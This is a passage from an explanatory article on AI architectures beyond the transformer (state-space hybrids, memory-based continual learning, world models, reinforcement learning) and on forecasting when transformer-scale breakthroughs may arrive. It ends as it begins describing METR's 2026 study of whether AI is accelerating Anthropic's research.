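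A state-space head saves less computation than a comparison of 10¹² attention scores with 10⁶ state updates suggests, because one update takes far more multiplications than one score. For a head with a state of 128 × 64 numbers, fading the old state, adding the new content and reading out the result takes about 25,000 multiplications per token. An attention head with keys and values of length 64 uses about 128 multiplications per pair of tokens. For a million tokens, the state-space head needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications and the attention head about 6.4 × 10¹³, a ratio of about 2,600. At a thousand tokens the ratio is about 2.6, so the saving is small for short texts.

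Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. But Mamba's fixed-size state can't keep a separate record of every token, so the model can't look up an exact phone number or variable name as a transformer can. The standard measure of progress, how well a model predicts text overall, may miss this weakness. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with good overall scores differed greatly in associative recall, the ability to retrieve what was paired with an item earlier in the text.

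### Hybrids that keep some attention

Developers have responded by keeping a little attention. AI21 Labs' Jamba model has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. HydraHead starts from a trained transformer, identifies the attention heads that do most of the long-range retrieval, and converts the others to a recurrent method, which can leave about one full-attention head for every seven recurrent ones. This suggests that a small part of the network handles exact lookup.

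Tan and colleagues collected 59 publicly documented model releases from 14 families and classified the 58 that disclosed enough detail.

| Period | Releases | One kind of attention or memory | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 10 | 17 |

Many of the 17 hybrids use only attention, combining full attention with attention over nearby tokens, and have no recurrent state. Tan and colleagues chose the sample by hand and work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the hybrids. Developers have also changed their minds. MiniMax returned to full attention for M2 but has since combined it with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. According to *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), its M3 model dates from June 2026 and has a context of a million tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next,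 from August, combines a recurrent state with sparse attention.

The newest savings come from reusing work between layers. Each layer of a sparse-attention model normally selects which tokens to attend to, but in five of the 27 releases from 2026, some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection.

So far, none of these designs looks like a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. If one layer in eight keeps full attention, the model cuts its attention computation by at most a factor of eight, and the remainder still grows with the square of the text length. Sparse attention can remove the quadratic growth, but the model then depends on choosing the right tokens. To match the transformer's advance over the LSTM, a recurrent or hybrid design would need a lead over the transformer that widens as compute grows, and the number of developers who have adopted hybrids cannot show that. We therefore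 don't yet know whether Altman's bet on a new architecture will prove right.

### What remains of the quadratic-time proof

Some people have argued that a replacement is necessary because mathematics rules out a fast way of computing attention. Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) as evidence that better engineering cannot remove this limit. Their paper, *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, shows that no method can compute attention in substantially fewer than n² steps for every possible input of n tokens, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture, is false. The result covers both exact answers and answers that may be wrong by a fixed percentage.

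The proof goes through a puzzle called Orthogonal Vectors. Imagine two lists of n people with the days on which each is busy. The puzzle is to determine whether some person on the first list and some person on the second are never busy on the same day. The obvious method checks all n² pairs. Duman Keles and colleagues showed that a fast attention method would also be a fast way to solve this puzzle:

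1. They turn each person into a vector of zeros and ones, and rewrite the puzzle so that the question becomes whether any pair of vectors has a dot product of at least some threshold t.
2. They use the first list as queries and the second as keys, after multiplying the keys by C = 2 log n.
3. In the simplest version, without the softmax division, the attention output for each query is the sum of e^(C × dot product) over all the keys.
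4. With 1,000 people on each list, e^C is a million. A pair that reaches the threshold therefore adds a million times as much as a pair that falls one short. Even 1,000 near misses add up to only a thousandth of one hit, so the size of the output reveals whether a hit exists.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was the reason to believe that Orthogonal Vectors is hard. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables makes a logical formula true. Under SETH, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ choices when the formulas are complicated enough. The variables of a 40-variable problem can be split in half, with one vector for each of the 2²⁰ ways of setting each half. This gives two lists of about a million vectors each. Two vectors, one from each list, are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy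 the formula. A fast method for Orthogonal Vectors would therefore be a fast method for satisfiability, which would contradict SETH.

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH and the related Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow and Gasarch covered the result on 28 October in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on their blog *Computational Complexity*. The proof about attention has therefore lost its original support. This does not show that a fast way of computing attention exists, or even that one is likely.

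A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but the argument above does not show the reverse. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors, and that the conjecture that it needs about n² steps is still open. The step from Orthogonal Vectors to attention never relied on SETH, so the conjecture still implies that attention is quadratic. Chukhin also proved a version of the conjecture outright, but only for a restricted kind of computation, circuits with a fixed number of layers.

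The conjecture is on weaker ground than it was a year ago, because SETH no longer supports it and another long-trusted conjecture of the same type, about finding three numbers that add up to zero, was also refuted in October. Still, the new satisfiability algorithms are only slightly faster than the old limit. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker hypothesis, which rules out much bigger speed-ups, remains plausible. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who has long doubted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result", but says it opens the possibility of much more efficient computing in many settings.

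Better algorithms for attention do exist when the key vectors are very short. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, found one whose running time, for keys of length d, grows roughly as n^(2 − 2/(k+1)), where k is d/2 rounded down. For a million tokens this gives:

| Length of keys | Exponent of n | Steps, ignoring hidden factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 10⁶ |
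| 4 or 5 | 1.33 | 10⁸ |
| 8 or 9 | 1.6 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 64, as in the 2017 transformer | 1.94 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Any length, computed directly | 2 | 10¹² |

At the length the transformer used, the gain is little more than a factor of two. The hidden factors, which depend on the length of the keys and the precision of the answer, would almost certainly outweigh it.

The dispute also matters less for Mamba than it may seem to. Mamba is a state-space model, which computes something other than attention, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it. The bound doesn't apply to sparse attention either, because sparse attention gives up the guarantee of a correct answer on every possible input. A practical system doesn't need that guarantee, since it only has to work well on the texts people give it.

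### The Rush–Frankle bet

Two AI researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, have a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art position" on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush bet against him.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle is well placed. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a forecasting question that resolves on 2 January, shows 98% from 19 forecasters. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, shows only 64%. Neither figure is dated. The lower market figure is odd because the market uses the bet's own wording, "Transformer-like", which should be easier to satisfy than the forecasting question's "transformer models". The gap more likely reflects thin trading or an out-of-date price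 than real disagreement about the technology.

The wording could still make the result hard to judge. A model with seven recurrent layers for every attention layer may or may not count as transformer-like, and the leading closed labs disclose too little about their designs for outsiders to check. A win for Frankle would also be weak evidence about whether a better design exists, because the LSTM still held records in 2017, when the transformer had already been published.

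One trader on Manifold sold a position against the transformer because they had concluded that AI research would mostly stop searching for new architectures and concentrate on better reinforcement learning. If that is right, the next breakthrough will not settle bets against the transformer.

### Learning that lasts after release

A language model's parameters stay fixed after release. The model can use the text in its context, but it loses anything it learned from that text once the text is gone. An office assistant built on such a model may make a mistake on Friday that a colleague corrected on Monday. This is why Hassabis lists continual learning among the missing abilities.

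The obvious remedy, continuing to train the model on new material, can erase older skills because each update changes parameters that also store them. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, tends to occur when a network trains only on new material. A useful method has to select what is worth storing, store it quickly and preserve what the model has already learned.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google introduced at the start of 2025, tries to do this with a small network that serves as memory and keeps training while the model runs. For each token, the model produces a key k and a value v, and the memory M tries to produce the value from the key. The error is

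loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The model then adjusts the memory to reduce that error. It also shrinks the old contents slightly, so that unused material fades:

M ← (1 − α)M − θ × (slope of the loss)

Suppose the memory is a single number, 0.5, which is multiplied by a key to predict a value. For a key of 2, the prediction is 1. If the true value is 3, the loss is 4 and its slope is −8. With θ at 0.1 and no fading, the memory rises by 0.8 to 1.3. When the same pair appears again, the prediction is 2.6, so the error is much smaller and the memory rises by only 0.16. The memory therefore changes much more for unexpected information than for familiar information. The full method also carries some of each adjustment over to the following tokens, because the text just after a surprise is often important too.

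Tan and colleagues describe one version, Titans-MAG, as a hybrid with two branches. One applies attention to a window of recent tokens, the other reads from the long-term memory, and a learned gate combines their outputs. This is close to the designs that add attention to Mamba, but the main difference is that Titans updates its memory with a learning step, while Mamba simply fades its old state and adds the new input.

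In Google's tests, Titans found facts hidden in very long texts, including texts of more than 2 million tokens, better than the designs it was compared with. This is evidence of a longer working memory but not yet of lasting learning, because the memory covers one long text and the main parameters never change.

Nested Learning, which a team including the same three researchers presented in November 2025, goes further by treating a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. If one block updates after every chunk of text, another after every 16 chunks and another after every 256, then after 1,000 chunks they will have changed 1,000, 62 and 3 times. The fast block can pick up new details at once, while the slow block changes only in response to patterns that last. If the fast block loses something, the slower ones may still hold it.

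The team built a test model called HOPE on this principle. Google reported that it predicted text better than an ordinary transformer of similar size and handled long contexts well. The models were small. HOPE's advantage might grow with scale, as the transformer's did from a modest start, but many ideas that look good in small models don't work in larger ones.

Compute-equivalent gain is a poor way to measure an advance like this, because extra pretraining wouldn't teach a model about a company's private code, which isn't in the training data. A better test would be to put one system on a project for six months and compare its speed and mistakes in the first and last months. If it improved as much as a new employee does, without losing its other skills, most people would call the method a transformer-scale breakthrough. Hassabis, who equates learning with intelligence, would have little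 reason to disagree.

### World models

A language model predicts words, including words about physical events. It may correctly state that a glass breaks when it falls but be unable to estimate where a particular glass will land if a robot nudges it. A world model makes such estimates. From the current situation and a possible action, it predicts what will happen, so a system can compare several actions before trying any.

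Researchers disagree about what the model should predict. Yann LeCun favours a method called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which never tries to produce an image. Training works roughly as follows:

1. One network, the encoder, turns part of a video into a vector.
2. A second encoder turns the missing part of the same video into another vector.
3. A predictor estimates the second vector from the first.
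4. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real vector.

To predict the pixels in a video of a car driving past a tree, a model has to predict the position of every leaf. JEPA's vectors can omit the leaves and keep the movement of the car. But if the encoders gave the same vector for every video, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. In Meta's video models, the second encoder is a slowly updated copy of the first, and training never adjusts it directly to make the prediction easier. In practice, this prevents the encoders from collapsing to a single vector.

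To use such a model for planning, a robot encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the result of many possible movements, and carries out the one whose predicted vector is closest to the goal. It then takes a new picture and plans again. Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. A robot using the model could follow commands to move objects it had never seen before, Transformer reports. The robot recordings lasted nearly as little time as the 50 hours a teenager spends learning to drive, but moving a cup is a much simpler skill, and the model had already been trained on more video than anyone could watch in a lifetime.

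Google DeepMind's Genie models generate images. The original Genie, from 2024, was trained on videos of platform games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. The model had to summarize the change between one frame and the next as one of eight codes, and those codes turned out to work as controls. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in at 24 frames a second, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Three minutes is 4,320 frames, each built on the ones before, so small errors can build up.

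JEPA is mainly a training method, despite the word "architecture" in its name. The encoders in V-JEPA 2 are transformers, and so are the main components of the original Genie. A successful world model of either kind would therefore not be a breakthrough by the strict count, which includes only new architectures. By the loose count, it could be a very large one if it gave robots and other agents a general understanding of cause and effect.

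According to Transformer, planning with learned models has so far worked only on fairly short, specific tasks. AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, hopes to extend it to abstract problems, such as breaking a goal like entering a new market into steps and predicting the result of each. Language models already do some of this planning, though not reliably.

### Learning from experience

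Labs already use reinforcement learning to build models, but David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want it to be the main source of a system's knowledge. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data can take AI only up to roughly what humans already know. They want agents to learn from a continuous stream of their own actions and the results, and to pursue goals measured by real-world outcomes. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in its user's heart rate and sleep over several months instead of from a person's opinion of its advice.

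Today's reasoning models mostly learn from short problems with a clear final answer. A model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single signal of right or wrong, which doesn't show which step mattered. On a project that takes a year, it would receive that signal only once, at the end.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, offers a way round this. The system keeps an estimate V of how well things are likely to turn out from each situation s, and corrects it as soon as the next situation s′ looks better or worse than expected:

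V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is any reward received on the way, γ discounts future rewards and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of finishing a project at 0.5 before a test and 0.8 after passing it. With no reward yet, γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the earlier estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.3, to 0.53. The agent learns about the value of its earlier position long before the project ends. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system seems to work in much the same way, though researchers made that connection years after Sutton and Barto wrote down the mathematics.

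The strongest evidence for learning without human examples comes from games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with no human games to copy. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But it had played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Unlike a game of Go, most jobs can't be restarted instantly and don't end with a winner.

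Mathematics and programming lie in between, because a computer can check many answers automatically. That may be one reason AI has advanced so much faster in these fields than in ordinary office work. A good world model could help in other fields by letting an agent practise in simulation, so researchers often treat world models and reinforcement learning as parts of one programme.

Whether success here would be a new breakthrough depends partly on what counts as one. If the methods behind today's reasoning models gradually spread to longer and messier tasks, Hassabis, who traces them back to AlphaGo, could call it incremental progress. An agent that started with little or no human text and learned most of what a person knows would be a far bigger advance, and nobody has come close to building one. Sutton argues in his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods backed by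 a lot of computation usually beat systems built around human knowledge. Developers often cite the essay in favour of scaling language models, though Sutton now considers those models a poor foundation.

### Can long contexts, notes and tools do the same job?

The rival view is that developers can get most of these abilities by giving an ordinary transformer a long context and external tools. The context can hold a project's full history, and when it fills up, the model can write notes to a file and consult them later. For physical or numerical questions, the model can call or write a simulator, which provides some of what a built-in world model would. *Transformer* observes that language models might reach AGI, a loosely defined term, before any of the alternatives are ready.

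The best evidence for this is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which it reached only when it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Its parameters were the same either way, so its apparent inability to learn an unfamiliar environment was largely due to losing its earlier reasoning.

One limit of the approach is length. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours takes in about 120,000 words, or roughly 160,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens holds about six days of reading. A working year would come to around 37 million tokens, and full attention over that much text would need more than 1,300 times as many scores as a million tokens does. A model also may not use a large context well. Tan and colleagues note that adding more candidates can make it harder for a model to retrieve the right one. Sequence processing that needs less compute could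 matter most here, because it would make the rival approach more practical, though it wouldn't be a transformer-scale advance itself.

Notes can hold facts, decisions and instructions, but some skills are hard to write down. Developers could teach the model these skills by retraining it every few weeks on records of its work, which would be a slow form of continual learning with no new architecture. This would raise privacy and cost problems, and developers would still have to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

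A long trial on one real project would help decide between the two views. If an agent with a large context and good notes kept improving for months, the case for Titans-like memory would rest mostly on lower running costs. If it improved for only a week and then repeated mistakes already recorded in its notes, it would lack something that more context does not supply.

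## How can the number needed be turned into a date?

To turn the number of breakthroughs needed into a date, a forecaster must also estimate how often transformer-scale breakthroughs arrive and how long labs take to make full use of them. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026, about nine years after the transformer, counts only new architectures and so thinks nothing of its size has appeared since. This forecaster wants to know the chance that every missing breakthrough will arrive within three years, by the end of 2029.

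### Lindy's law

The simplest method uses only the time since the last breakthrough. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that something with an unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians guessed how long shows would run. If a run has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

P = t / (a + t)

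In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied this to AI on Astral Codex Ten. With a = 9, the chance of another transformer-scale breakthrough is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, a = 16, so the chance is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within 16. Alexander concluded that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance of finding one within three to five years.

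The formula rests on the idea that someone who looks at a run at a random moment is as likely to be in its first half as its second. The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same idea to give a 95% range for the time remaining, from 1/39 of the run's current age to 39 times that age. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that Gott tested the range on 44 Broadway plays, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 fell inside it. The test was easy to pass because the range is so wide. For the transformer, it runs from 12 weeks to 351 years.

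Ord also shows that such estimates can be right on average even when most of them are far off. Lindy's law predicts that a 90-year-old will live another 90 years and a one-year-old only one more, and these errors balance across a population. The law works best when age is almost the only thing known, and people know more than that about AI. Alexander's own list of advances has a gap of 43 years followed by one of seven.

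The formula's result also depends heavily on the date of the last breakthrough. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given an 89% chance of another breakthrough by 2026, but by the strict count none came. A forecaster who counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a breakthrough would set a at 2 and get a 60% chance of another within three years.

### A constant rate

A Poisson model uses a rate instead of an age. It assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random and that the chance is the same every year, whatever has happened before. If λ is the average number per year, the chance of exactly k breakthroughs in t years is

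P(k) = (λt)ᵏ × e^(−λt) / k!

Suppose the rate is one every nine years.

1. Over three years the expected number, λt, is 3/9, or 0.333.
2. The chance of no breakthrough is e^(−0.333), or 0.717.
3. The chance of exactly one is 0.333 × 0.717, or 0.239.
4. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.717, or about 28%.
5. The chance of at least two is 1 − 0.717 − 0.239, or about 4%.

The median wait is about six years for one breakthrough and 15 years for two. The median for one is below the nine-year average because a few very long waits pull the average up.

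Lindy's law and the Poisson model are closely related. Ord starts with a constant rate k that nobody knows, which could equally be anything from zero to some high value K. Averaging the survival chance e^(−kt) over all those rates gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). Dividing S(a + t) by S(a) then gives a/(a + t), the chance under Lindy's law of going another t years without a breakthrough. The true rate is constant, but each year without a breakthrough makes slower rates more likely. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one breakthrough within t years is t/(a + t), and the chance of at least two is the square of that.

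| Years from now | One, known rate | One, unknown rate (Lindy) | Two, known rate | Two, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 25% | 4% | 6% |
| 9 | 63% | 50% | 26% | 25% |
| 20 | 89% | 69% | 65% | 48% |
| 50 | More than 99% | 85% | 97% | 72% |

The choice hardly matters over the next three years but matters a lot over 20, because a forecaster who does not know the rate has to allow for the possibility that it is very slow.

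### When the number itself is uncertain

Few experts are sure how many breakthroughs are missing. A forecaster can give each possible number a weight, work out the chance of making that many breakthroughs by a given date, and add up the weighted chances. The weights here are only for illustration.

| Breakthroughs needed | Weight | Chance within 3 years | Chance if the search runs five times faster |
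|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 40% | 28% | 81% |
| Two | 30% | 4% | 50% |
| **Weighted total** | | **43%** | **77%** |

The total of 43% is roughly 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.04, and 30 of the 43 points come from the possibility that no breakthrough is missing. The median wait for all the necessary breakthroughs is about five years, with a one in ten chance of waiting more than 24. These estimates cover only the breakthroughs. Even if none are missing, labs may need years of scaling and engineering to reach human level.

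The odds given to each number needed can matter as much as the pace of breakthroughs. In December 2025, Hassabis guessed that one or two more were needed. If those are equally likely and breakthroughs come every nine years on average, the chance of human-level AI within three years is 16%. In April 2026, he gave even odds that no more were needed, which raises the chance to 58% at the same pace.

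The weights also assume that no more than two breakthroughs are missing. If the forecaster moves ten points from "two" to "five", the three-year chance falls only from 43% to 42%, but the chance of still waiting after 20 years rises from 15% to 21%. An older model that Epoch AI reviewed allowed for the possibility that researchers had found only a small fraction of the insights AGI needs. It counted discoveries since 1945 at least as important as the LSTM and assumed they would keep arriving at a steady pace. Its median date for AGI was after the year 3000. Epoch AI's staff gave it 3% of the weight among five models.

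### How little the past reveals about the rate

The rate of one every nine years is a guess from very little data. Since 2010 there has been one transformer-scale breakthrough by the strict count, two if deep learning is included, and five by the loose count. The table shows the range of rates that fit each count reasonably well. At the slowest rate in each range, there is only a 2.5% chance of that many breakthroughs or more, and at the fastest, only a 2.5% chance of that many or fewer.

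| Breakthroughs in 16 years | Slowest plausible rate | Fastest plausible rate | Chance of one within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One every 632 years | One every 2.9 years | 0.5% to 65% |
| Two | One every 66 years | One every 2.2 years | 4% to 74% |
| Five | One every 10 years | One every 1.4 years | 26% to 89% |

A single event is compatible with almost anything. Two events narrow the range a little, mostly by ruling out the slowest rates.

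Dorsch's *The Lindy Effect*, a post on a personal website, describes a convenient way to update such an estimate. The forecaster represents beliefs about the rate with a gamma distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. Each year without an event adds 1 to β, and each event adds 1 to α. If α is 1 and β is 9, the mean is one breakthrough every nine years, and the forecast matches Lindy's law exactly. Another year without a breakthrough would lower the estimated rate by a tenth, and a breakthrough tomorrow would double it.

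In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that because experts persistently disagree, most people should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates instead of choosing short or long timelines. He defines transformative AI partly as AI that can at least double the speed of scientific progress. In August 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for it was 2038, but that he could not rule it out within nine months. Anyone who forecasts only from the rate of past breakthroughs will find a similarly wide range hard to avoid, because there have been so few.

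### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster can also start with an educated guess about how hard the problem is, then revise it to account for the years of failure. Davidson (2021) applied this method to AGI as a whole in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI.

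Davidson treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the trials begin. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After the 64 years of failure to 2020, that is 1/66, which gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

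His remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N. A second number, v, sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

His central choices are N = 300 and v = 1. With these values, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because a chance that low already made such a long wait likely. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%.

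When v is 1, the chance of success within t trials is t/(N − 1 + n + t), which is Lindy's law with N − 1 years added to the age. For a breakthrough like the transformer, n is 9 and t is 3. The three-year chance is then 23% if the forecaster's original chance for a single year was one in two, as in Laplace's rule, 14% if it was one in ten, and 7% if it was one in 30.

The result therefore depends heavily on the starting guess. Davidson chose his by comparing AGI with other large efforts, including 11 ambitious scientific and engineering projects that took a median of 75 years. For a transformer-scale breakthrough, the natural comparison is with the gaps between past breakthroughs, but the length of those gaps depends on the disputed question of what counts as a breakthrough.

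A commenter on LessWrong, replying to a summary called *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, objected that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. Davidson has a partial answer. If the forecaster instead sets the chance of success over, say, the first 20 years, it makes almost no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But the forecaster still has to choose that probability. The method also leaves out evidence about how close AI already is to human level. That was reasonable for a first guess in 2021, but in 2026 it discards most of what is known.

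### More researchers and harder ideas

Assuming a constant annual rate leaves out the growth of the field and the possibility that researchers have already found the easy ideas. Alexander argues that the two usually roughly cancel out, since fields gain researchers as their problems get harder, but that AI's unusual growth should make breakthroughs come faster than Lindy's law predicts.

Davidson makes the trade-off explicit with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

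dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Each advance makes the next one harder if φ is negative and easier if φ is positive. Davidson assumes φ is below 1, because in the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate. He then counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grows by roughly 11% a year, which gives about ten trials every year. A constant rate is therefore a reasonable model of a fast-growing field, provided the difficulty rises as fast as the research grows.

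At 11% annual growth, the total amount of research ever done doubles every 6.6 years. If each breakthrough requires that total to double, breakthroughs will arrive 6.6 years apart. If each requires it to triple, they will arrive 10.5 years apart. If ideas do not get harder to find, each year of a researcher's work has the same chance of producing a breakthrough. The next three years would contain about 60% as much work as the last nine, so the chance of a breakthrough within three years would be 45% rather than 28%.

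Growth affects Lindy's law in the same way. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that when the number of people asking the question grows exponentially, the typical asker is only one doubling time from the end of the wait. At 11% annual growth, this cuts the median wait from nine years to 6.6.

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted research effort, and 15% when he counted the compute used in the largest training run. After combining these estimates and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

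All these figures assume that people do the research. If AI made the search five times faster, the forecaster with the illustrative weights would raise the chance to 77%, so evidence about the actual speed-up is very important.

### Breakthroughs that depend on one another

The 4% chance of two breakthroughs within three years applies to a single search that finds them one after the other. If separate teams searched for the two at the same time, each at a rate of one breakthrough every nine years, the chance that both succeed would be 28% × 28%, or 8%. If one discovery supplied both, for example a memory system that also made long-term planning reliable, the chance would be 28%. Using 28% would raise the forecast based on the illustrative weights from 43% to 50%.

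Dependence between breakthroughs can also delay them. A team may be unable to start on long-term planning until another team has solved memory, and solving memory could reveal a problem that nobody had counted. The difficulty of one breakthrough is also evidence about the others. If the first comes quickly, the rate is probably higher than the forecaster thought.

Davidson tested versions of his model in which AGI needs several separate achievements, which he suggests could be breakthroughs. He assumed the achievements were independent, which he called "fairly unrealistic". Success is very unlikely in the early years of these versions and more likely later, since every achievement must be in place. But after about 50 years of effort, the versions with many steps gave annual chances of success within a factor of two of his simple model's, because they made no assumption about how many steps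 remained in 2020 and only one might have been left. A forecaster who believes that exactly two remain is adding information Davidson deliberately left out, and the forecast depends on whether that belief is right.

### From invention to full use

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. With the same illustrative weights and one breakthrough every nine years, adding a delay after the last breakthrough changes the forecast as follows.

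| Delay after the last breakthrough | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 66% |
| 2 years | 34% | 60% |
| 5 years | 30% | 50% |

With a five-year delay, a new breakthrough can't contribute by the end of 2029, so human-level AI could arrive by then only if none are needed. Alexander expects a much shorter delay next time, which seems right for a better architecture that labs could train on the same data and run on the same chips.

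The delay after an invention is less clear for continual learning. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, drawing on the researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that developers cannot turn a model trained by imitation into a continual learner and would have to train it for continual learning from the start. Another reader doubted that but noted that if a company's copy of a model learns from its work, the company has to start again whenever the developer releases a better model. Labs would have to solve problems like this after the invention, and more compute would not necessarily help. But if the key idea is already in a paper from 2024 or 2025, part of the delay is over.

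### Do trends already include the breakthroughs?

Another of Alexander's arguments would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary. He says that in the past, when scaling up one paradigm stopped improving results, a new paradigm let progress continue. Labs have little reason to gamble on a replacement while language models keep improving. If the models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try the ideas they already have, after which progress would resume from the same point at the same rate. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even for someone who thinks language models will never reach AGI.

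The trend already includes chatbots and reasoning models, so a forecaster who extends it and then adds nine years for the next breakthrough may be counting the same delay twice. Some well-known forecasts avoid counting breakthroughs for this reason. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then treated expected improvements in algorithms as extra compute. Her method treats an advance like the transformer as part of a growth rate. Her median date was 2050.

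Alexander again uses Lindy's law to estimate how long a trend will last. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he dates the current era of scaling from 2019, which suggests it will last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The same formula gives a 30% chance that it ends within three.

The best recent evidence for his view is the arrival of reasoning models, which kept abilities rising while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. But progress sped up rather than holding steady. Besides the steeper slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Baciak and colleagues cite a study by Kwa and colleagues in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated progress.

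Older history is less encouraging. Baciak and colleagues include two "AI winters", long periods of reduced funding and interest, one before 1986 and one after. Alexander's example of the airspeed record also weakens his case. Several generations of engines raised the record, but it stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. AI companies have far more money and a far stronger incentive than the builders of record-breaking aircraft, so a long stall is less likely, but a few months may be too optimistic.

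A trend also gives no information about abilities that its benchmarks do not test. A model without continual learning could keep improving at mathematics and programming. If continual learning needs a different kind of model from the start, the first ones would probably be worse than the best language models at almost everything else, and would need to improve a lot before they could continue the old trend.

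## Is AI speeding up the search for breakthroughs?

Searching five times faster would raise the illustrative chance of making every missing breakthrough within three years from 43% to 77%. Whether AI can speed up the search that much depends on which part of research it accelerates. Much lab work is routine, such as writing code, fixing faults and tuning settings. A team could do this work twice as fast and still wait years for someone to have an idea like building a translator without recurrence.

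The most detailed evidence comes from an outside study of Anthropic that measured the overall pace of progress. Smaller experiments show more directly what kinds of ideas AI finds.

### METR's study of Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, a small team from METR investigated whether AI was accelerating the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

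According to extracts from the findings on thezvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal documents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

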